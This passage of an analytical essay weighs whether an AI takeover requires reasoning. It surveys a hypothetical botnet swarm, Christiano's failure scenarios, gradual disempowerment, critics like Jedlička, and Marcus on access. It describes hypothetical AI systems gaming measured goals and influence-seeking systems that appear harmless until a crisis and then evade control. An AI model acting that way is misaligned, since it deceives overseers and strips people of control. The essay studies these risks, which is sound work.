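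A botnet of this size would not be a takeover by itself. It would not control people, who could disconnect the machines, erase them and start again. But recovery would be hard, because the people organising it would depend on the same computers for communication, payments and power. In *The Singularity*, a 2015 essay for Edge, Dennett guessed that if the internet crashed, panic could destroy society within days. That was probably too pessimistic, but a swarm that could threaten such a crash would have bargaining power.

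Amodei doesn't think such a swarm would be an example of power without reasoning. He expects the danger to come from greater capabilities, and he thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world. A sceptic may still insist that the swarm would only be matching patterns, but the argument would fail whether or not the swarm was reasoning. If it was only matching patterns, its success would refute the necessity premise, and if finding and exploiting new flaws counts as reasoning, its success would refute the inability premise.

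### Getting what people measure

A system does not have to beat its opponents if people give it power. Dennett thought this was the more likely danger. He was worried about clueless machines "being ceded authority far beyond their competence", not about machines more intelligent than people seizing control.

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this could happen. He thinks the usual picture, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its creators, is probably wrong.

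In his first scenario, the trouble comes from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Trial and error can find ways to persuade voters, but not to help them work out whom to vote for, because nobody can measure whether that help worked. Machine learning makes this difference matter more, since it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that score best.

Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a month, victims report 600 of them, and the city wants software to reduce the number of reports. One policy prevents 100 crimes, which lowers reports to 540. Another makes the reporting form so tedious that only 30 percent of victims complete it, which lowers reports to 300 without preventing any crime. Software that tries each policy in a few districts and keeps the one with fewer reports will choose the tedious form. It can do this without planning to deceive anyone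 or knowing what a crime is.

Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) gives the real example of YouTube's recommendation system, which was meant to increase engagement and did so by promoting controversy and misinformation. Such a system cannot follow an argument, yet it has influenced what very many people watch.

From there, Christiano's scenario goes roughly as follows:

1. Companies, police forces and legislatures rely more and more on systems that pursue measurable goals such as profit, few complaints or public approval.
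2. People notice that the measures no longer match what they wanted, and they correct them.
3. The whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to correct by thinking about it, so they automate the corrections too, and these also pursue something measurable.
4. Large attempts at reform fail because millions of automated systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, work against them.

People never all agree that things have gone wrong. They do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Human influence shrinks until it has little effect on where society is heading.

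In Christiano's second, more dramatic scenario, training searches through a vast number of ways for a system to behave. Some of these lead a system to seek influence, and such systems score well in training because doing well is a good way to get influence. They make themselves useful and look harmless. Then, during a war or some other crisis, many automated systems fail at once, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have any reason to behave. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out.

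The second scenario is not a counterexample to the premise that taking over the world requires logical thinking, since Christiano assumes systems capable of sophisticated reasoning about the world that can outthink the people and programs guarding against them. The first depends much more on trial and error and on people's willingness to rely on the results. Even there, Christiano expects human reasoning to lose to "new forms of reasoning", so he still assumes capable machines. One reader complained that the essay makes the ending sound too gentle. If armies are automated by then, people who objected would face a military force they could not defeat.

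### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this idea to the economy, culture and the state. They start from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, the need gets weaker:

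- **The economy.** AI replaces human labour and then human decisions, so people earn less and matter less to companies.
- **Culture.** AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch, and ideas can spread without being good for people.
- **The state.** A government that gets its revenue from AI instead of from its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

Each change makes the others more likely. Companies that grow rich through AI can influence public opinion and the law, and new laws may then let them automate more. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and that making each AI system do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent it. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

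In this account, an AI system can gain power by being useful enough for people to rely on it, without wanting power or planning to get it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and lists the competence of the AI systems as variable.

Useful enough can be well short of reliable. Suppose that a clerk costs an insurance company $40 per claim and gets 2 percent of claims wrong, that an AI system costs $1 per claim and gets 10 percent wrong, and that each mistake costs the company $200:

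Clerk: $40 + 0.02 × $200 = $44 per claim

AI system: $1 + 0.10 × $200 = $21 per claim

The company saves money by switching even though the AI system makes five times as many mistakes. If customers bear most of the cost of the mistakes, it has even more reason to switch. The argument from unreliability is therefore much weaker here than against a secret plot.

But replacing people in most jobs would take far more than processing claims. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI systems will become more capable than human experts in many fields, and much of what experts do is reasoning. A sceptic who thinks that LLMs cannot reason should doubt that they will ever become that capable. So the account shows that a takeover need not involve a scheming machine, but not that machines unable to reason could cause one.

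### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most developed criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and people as bystanders, and that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

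A Blue Rose Research poll from September 9, 2026, cited by Franzen, gives Jedlička some support. Of about 2,300 responses, 64 percent rated it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and 80 percent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. Worried people also do not necessarily act, or act effectively. Christiano's scenario includes popular movements for reform, which fail because they are badly directed or because the countries that adopt their reforms fall behind. Jedlička expects conflict over AI to cause upheavals of its own, possibly before the technology is very advanced, and does not claim that opposition would make the future safe.

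Another objection is that power would pass to a few people, not to machines. If AI does all the work, its owners would presumably get the profits and be able to spend them as they like. That could be terrible for everyone else, but it would not be an AI takeover as long as the owners could still change what the systems did. Christiano would reply that ownership can become a formality. He imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is shaping the world.

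In an online discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one critic argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible system helps people correct it or shut it down. If people disliked where things were going, they could ask their AI systems what to do and then change course. This would help a great deal if most people had such systems and wanted the same thing. However, a system that accepts correction from the company that owns it may not accept it from the public, and each company may be afraid to change course before its competitors do.

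A defender of the necessity premise might say that a handover is not a takeover. Bales leaves handovers aside because he uses "takeover" only when AI systems actively seize power. His definition makes the premise easier to defend but less reassuring, since people could lose control for good without a takeover in his sense.

### Marcus on access and extinction

Gary Marcus has long doubted that LLMs can reason, but he still considers them a risk. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in March 2023, he warned about "mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems such as GPT-4 that very many people use and that have access to the outside world. He mentioned a start-up that had just raised $350 million to connect LLMs to almost any software. "The critical variable is not intelligence but power", he wrote, adding that power often depends on access and that a single idiot with the nuclear codes could in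 principle destroy the world.

Marcus was thinking mainly of criminals and terrorists who use AI, and of disinformation that might lead to a nuclear war. He still considered LLMs a detour on the way to human-level AI. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed that month's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but not the later statement about the risk of extinction.

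Marcus (2026) rejected extinction scenarios again after Coxon's resignation, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, and his reasons had little to do with logic. He doubts that machines are trying to take over or will be soon, and says they are not superintelligent yet, though he presumes they eventually will be. Even a superintelligent machine with the worst intentions, he argues, would have to find a way to kill every last human, and he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would. He accuses the people who predict this of knowing nothing about how wars work. In October he was still warning that AI would cost lives and calling for more regulation (Moriarty, 2026, in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

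Marcus does not contradict himself by denying that LLMs reason while fearing what they will do with enough access, or by expecting superintelligence while doubting that it would kill everyone. His point about war is strong against claims of total extinction, because people are numerous, scattered and hard to eliminate. It is weaker against takeover, since a conqueror usually wants to govern the survivors.

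His example of the nuclear codes has the opposite limitation, because someone who launched the missiles would cause a catastrophe but would not control what followed. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* similarly argues that AI with a single dangerous skill could do enormous harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, but accepts that loss of control depends on AI with general abilities. Access can make up for a lack of intelligence when the aim is to destroy something. To stay in power, a system also has to deal with whatever people try next to stop it, unless they have become so dependent on it that they no longer try.
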